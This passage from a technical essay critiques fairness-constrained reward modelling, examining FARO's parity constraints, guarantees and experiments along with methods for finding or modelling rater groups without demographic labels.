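Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, 2026) kept a single reward model and added fairness constraints to its training. Their method, FARO, labels each comparison with a sensitive trait of either the user or someone described in the prompt. For each group, FARO calculates the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose. I will call this average "agreement".

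FARO offers three constraints on this agreement:

- *Demographic parity* keeps it within a set tolerance across groups.
- *Equalized odds* does the same separately for the comparisons that the model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly.
- *Counterfactual fairness* does the same among people who share another trait that may legitimately matter, such as age.

The names can be misleading. Demographic parity usually means that groups receive a favorable outcome equally often, but here it means something closer to equal accuracy. The counterfactual version is not a swap test, which would change a person's gender and compare the scores.

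The training objective, known as a Lagrangian, combines the usual loss with adjustable penalties:

minimize over reward models, maximize over penalties: loss + sum of (penalty × constraint violation)

An inner loop trains the reward model with the penalties fixed. An outer loop then raises the penalty on each constraint that the model violates and lowers the others, but never below zero. The two loops alternate, and the algorithm averages the resulting models.

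To save computation, FARO compares each group with a single reference group. This reduces the constraints needed for demographic parity across PRISM's eleven religious groups from 110 to 20. But if each group can differ from the reference by up to 5 points, two non-reference groups can differ from each other by up to 10.

### Does equal agreement help the minority?

The table applies demographic parity to responses A and B, with the majority supplying 90% of the comparisons.

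| Reward model | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with the minority |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone, no constraint | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| One score for everyone, exact parity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A score for each group, no constraint | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| A score for each group, exact parity | 0.59 | 0.59 |

If the reward model gives each response a single score for all raters, parity helps the minority, but only by making the scores for A and B equal. A policy tuned on those scores would keep the starting model's behavior. If the reward model is given each rater's group, parity hurts the minority badly. Minority members agree with each other more, so their preferences are easier to predict, and the simplest way to equalize agreement across groups is to predict those preferences less accurately.

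Parity can also lower the majority's agreement without helping anyone. If the minority were evenly split between A and B, its agreement would be 0.50 whatever scores the model gave them, so the model could reach parity only by lowering the majority's agreement to 0.50.

Equal agreement is therefore a poor goal by itself. A developer would do better to measure how far the agreement for each group falls below the best achievable for it, and to publish each group's results before and after adding the constraint. Choi and colleagues don't report such results for PRISM's groups, or name the trait they used to form those groups.

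### What FARO's guarantees cover

Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained reward model can violate its constraints. Part of the limit reflects imperfect optimization, which more computation can reduce. The rest is a statistical error of the order of

√(log(1/δ) / n)

where n is the size of the smallest group and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. PRISM has 8 Indigenous participants and 969 white ones. With δ at 0.05, the expression is 0.61 for n = 8 and 0.06 for n = 969. An unknown constant multiplies both figures, so only their ratio, about 11 to 1, means much. But agreement runs from 0 to 1, and a limit anywhere near 0.61 would permit almost any unfairness.

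The figure looks better if we count comparisons instead of people. *EXACT* (2026) reports that PRISM has about 19.5 comparisons per rater, so 8 people would supply about 156, and the figure would fall to 0.14. But this treats each person's comparisons as independent, which they are not. The proof also relies on convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack.

According to a further theorem, a fairer reward model produces a policy at least as fair as an unconstrained one would, apart from a small error. The proof goes from the fact that larger reward gaps produce larger gaps in the policy's probabilities to the conclusion that less disparity in the rewards must mean less disparity in the policy. This doesn't follow, because the starting model may have biases of its own.

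Suppose the starting model calls Emily "warm" in 80% of reference letters and "brilliant" in the rest, while it uses each word half the time for Greg. Raters prefer "brilliant" for Emily 80% of the time and have no preference for Greg. An ordinary reward model scores "brilliant" 1.39 higher than "warm" for Emily, and with β at 1 the tuned policy uses each word half the time for both candidates. Agreement for Greg is 0.50 whatever the reward model does, so exact parity requires it to score the two words equally for Emily. The tuned policy then still calls her "warm" 80% of the time. The constrained reward model is fairer by FARO's definition but produces a less fair policy than the ordinary one.

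Another result in the paper puts an upper limit on how much fairness can worsen as the policy moves away from the starting model. This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee that fairness will improve.

### What FARO's experiments show

Choi and colleagues trained FARO reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models. They then ran BBQ, a test with questions like the earlier one about the bombing. The table gives the bias scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions; lower scores are better.

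| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

A demographic parity constraint cut Gemma's bias by more than half, while the model's accuracy on ambiguous questions fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. The same constraint reduced bias by 23% for Phi and 20% for Qwen. Equalized odds reduced bias by between 5% and 12%.

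These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the constraints, because "original" means the language model before any reward training. Ordinary training on PRISM might have reduced bias too. The comparisons lack a baseline reward model trained on the same preference data without constraints.

In a second test, each FARO model picked the best of ten responses to prompts that mention people's identities, and a separate classifier scored the toxicity of the chosen response. Equalized odds, the weakest constraint for Gemma on BBQ, was by far the strongest for Gemma here. The responses chosen under it had 19% of the toxicity of Gemma's ordinary output, compared with 46% under demographic parity. For Phi and Qwen, no constraint reduced toxicity by more than about 9%. The inconsistent order of the constraints suggests that no definition of fairness is clearly better than the others.

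Training and testing are also mismatched, because PRISM's demographic traits belong to its participants, while both tests concern people described in text. As the reference letter example showed, a reward model can be fair to its raters but unfair to the people described. Lower bias on BBQ is welcome, but it isn't evidence that any group of raters is better represented. The reduction might come from the PRISM data, or from the penalties making the scores less extreme.

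The paper's experiment with American census data avoids this mismatch because it constrains and tests the same groups. A demographic parity constraint on predictions of who has a job reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. But employment is a recorded fact, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups that want different things. The main chatbot experiments also used the reward models to choose among answers instead of tuning a policy, so the claimed transfer is largely untested.

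### Finding groups without labels

Many datasets have no demographic labels, and even PRISM has 86 people with "Prefer not to say" for ethnicity. Some methods look for groups in the choices themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues' version starts with several reward models and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes their choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters.

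Suppose a rater chooses B in eight of ten comparisons like the one about the sick mother. Those choices are about 130 times more probable under the minority's reward model than under the majority's, so it is easy to assign the rater to the minority group. After a single choice of B, the ratio is only 3 to 1. The method therefore needs several comparisons from each rater and a code that links them to that rater. The developer must also decide how many groups to look for.

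In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, the algorithm sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds, but conditions were close to ideal, with two groups of equal size and clearly different tastes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) warns that small clusters tend to overfit, which can disrupt the next round of assignments. Its solution lets each rater contribute slightly to the clusters they don't belong to, though this presumably also pulls a small cluster toward the larger ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that coarse clusters can hide differences between subgroups, and proposes a method without explicit clusters.

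Some datasets don't have rater codes. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses that case, but for control tasks rather than language. A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each response, which may show that people disagree. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that this avoids identifying users but rules out tailoring answers to individuals.

### Modeling individual raters

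A developer could even train a separate reward model for each rater. *EXACT* includes this as a baseline for ten randomly chosen PRISM participants, with about 20 comparisons each. Accuracy was 50%, 55% or 59%, depending on the base model, which is little better than chance.

Raj's method for correcting people's use of the rating slider shows how to borrow information from other raters:

estimate = ω × (the rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average for all raters)

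The weight ω is the variance between raters divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling error in the rater's own estimate. If the variance and the sampling error are equal, the rater's own data get half the weight. Borrowing from other raters' data reduced the error in predicted scores by 8.6%, compared with 7.0% when each rater's correction used only their own data.

But the correction only stretches and shifts the scores from a pooled reward model. It doesn't change their order, so accuracy in predicting which response a rater prefers stayed at 68.3%. If the pooled model scores response A above response B, A will still score higher after the correction for a minority rater.

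The reward model in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) can rank the same responses differently for different people. It combines several shared scoring functions, weighted differently for each person. Training splits each rater's comparisons in two, adjusts the rater's weights on one part and measures the loss on the other. It then uses that loss to improve the shared functions and the starting weights, so that the model can adapt to a new person from a few comparisons.

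Their training also puts extra emphasis on raters whose loss remains high after this adjustment. Someone with unusual preferences can therefore get this emphasis without belonging to any recorded category. This could help Dana and Alex, the invented participants whose answers ended up under "Prefer not to say".

### Unusual preferences or careless answers?

Distributionally robust training applies the same idea without modeling individuals. The developer could minimize the average loss over the 2% of raters with the highest loss, instead of over all raters. Any group that makes up at least 2% of raters must have an average loss no higher than that, so the method limits the group's loss even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to it. But in a pool of 1,500 raters, that 2% is only 30 people, and some of them may have clicked at random, so the limit may be too high to be much use.

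Methods for cleaning noisy data work against small groups. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each rater's reliability and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. Among 227 raters in the MultiPref dataset, it classed most as reliable and discounted the choices of a substantial minority.

Judging raters by their agreement with the majority could silence a small group. Suppose a model treats A as the correct answer for the user with the sick mother. Majority raters choose A 70% of the time, a person clicking at random 50%, and a thoughtful minority rater 10%. The minority rater then looks less reliable than someone who never read the responses. A developer could tell the two apart by showing raters some pairs twice, since the minority rater would usually repeat the same choice. Without such a check, robust training may give careless raters more influence, and noise reduction may discard the choices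 of minority raters.

### Checking a named group still requires labels

Methods that don't use demographic labels can find patterns of preference, but they can't identify which groups hold them. A cluster might contain people who like short answers, or people from several religions who share a view of family duty.

Good overall results don't show that a reward model serves a particular group well. Suppose 1,500 raters, 31 of them Muslim, each supply the same number of comparisons, and a reward model predicts 68% of their choices correctly. Accuracy could be 40% for the Muslim raters and 68.6% for everyone else, or 90% for the Muslim raters and 67.5% for everyone else. Without labels for the raters' religion, developers can't tell these two cases apart.

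A developer could keep the labels out of training by using unlabeled choices to train the reward model and recruiting a separate panel of volunteers who state their religion for testing only. The panel would need enough members of each group to give a useful estimate, and the developer would have to keep the panel's records secure.
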